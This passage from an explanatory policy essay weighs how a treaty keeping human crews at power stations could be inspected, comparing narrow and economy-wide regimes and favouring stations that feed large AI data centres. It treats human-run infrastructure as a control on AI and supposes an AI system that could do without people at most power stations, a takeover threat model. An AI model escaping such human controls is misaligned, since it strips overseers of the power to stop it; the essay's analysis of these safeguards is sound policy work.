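Access is particularly hard to negotiate where civilian and military work share a building. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, partly because governments disagreed about trade secrets and biodefence research. The United States rejected a draft system in 2001. Either government could raise similar objections to inspecting a power station that supplies a military base or a secret data centre, and might try to keep it off the list.

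Under the minimum regime, states would not have to let others read their control software, a demand they would be especially likely to refuse. They would still have to let foreign inspectors enter a control room within hours. Missile inspections at Votkinsk suggest that rivals can accept a permanent foreign presence, but inspectors there had much narrower access than staffing inspectors would need.

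### A few stations or the whole economy

Extending the same monthly visits to 10,000 power stations, ports and factories would take about 3,200 full-time inspectors in each country. Annual visits would take about 270, but a violation could go undiscovered for many months. Each industry would also need its own list of reserved actions, and the inspectors would gradually learn the workings of much of the country's economy. Daley's cycle of suspicion would be much harder to control on that scale.

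An agreement on 20 stations is far easier to verify, but gives much less protection. If those stations supplied 5% of a country's electricity, the government could automate the stations supplying the other 95% without breaking the agreement. An AI system that no longer needed people at most power stations could probably do without the other 20. The argument for keeping people in critical work holds only if AI depends on them nearly everywhere, and the two governments would also need most other industrial countries to join.

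A narrow agreement could be more valuable if the two governments chose the power stations that supply the biggest AI data centres rather than the largest stations. A crew that refused to run one of these stations would cut off power to the machines that most worry both governments. The data centres' owners could respond by building their own generators, so the treaty would have to cover those as well. Both governments would also be most reluctant to open these sites to foreign inspectors.
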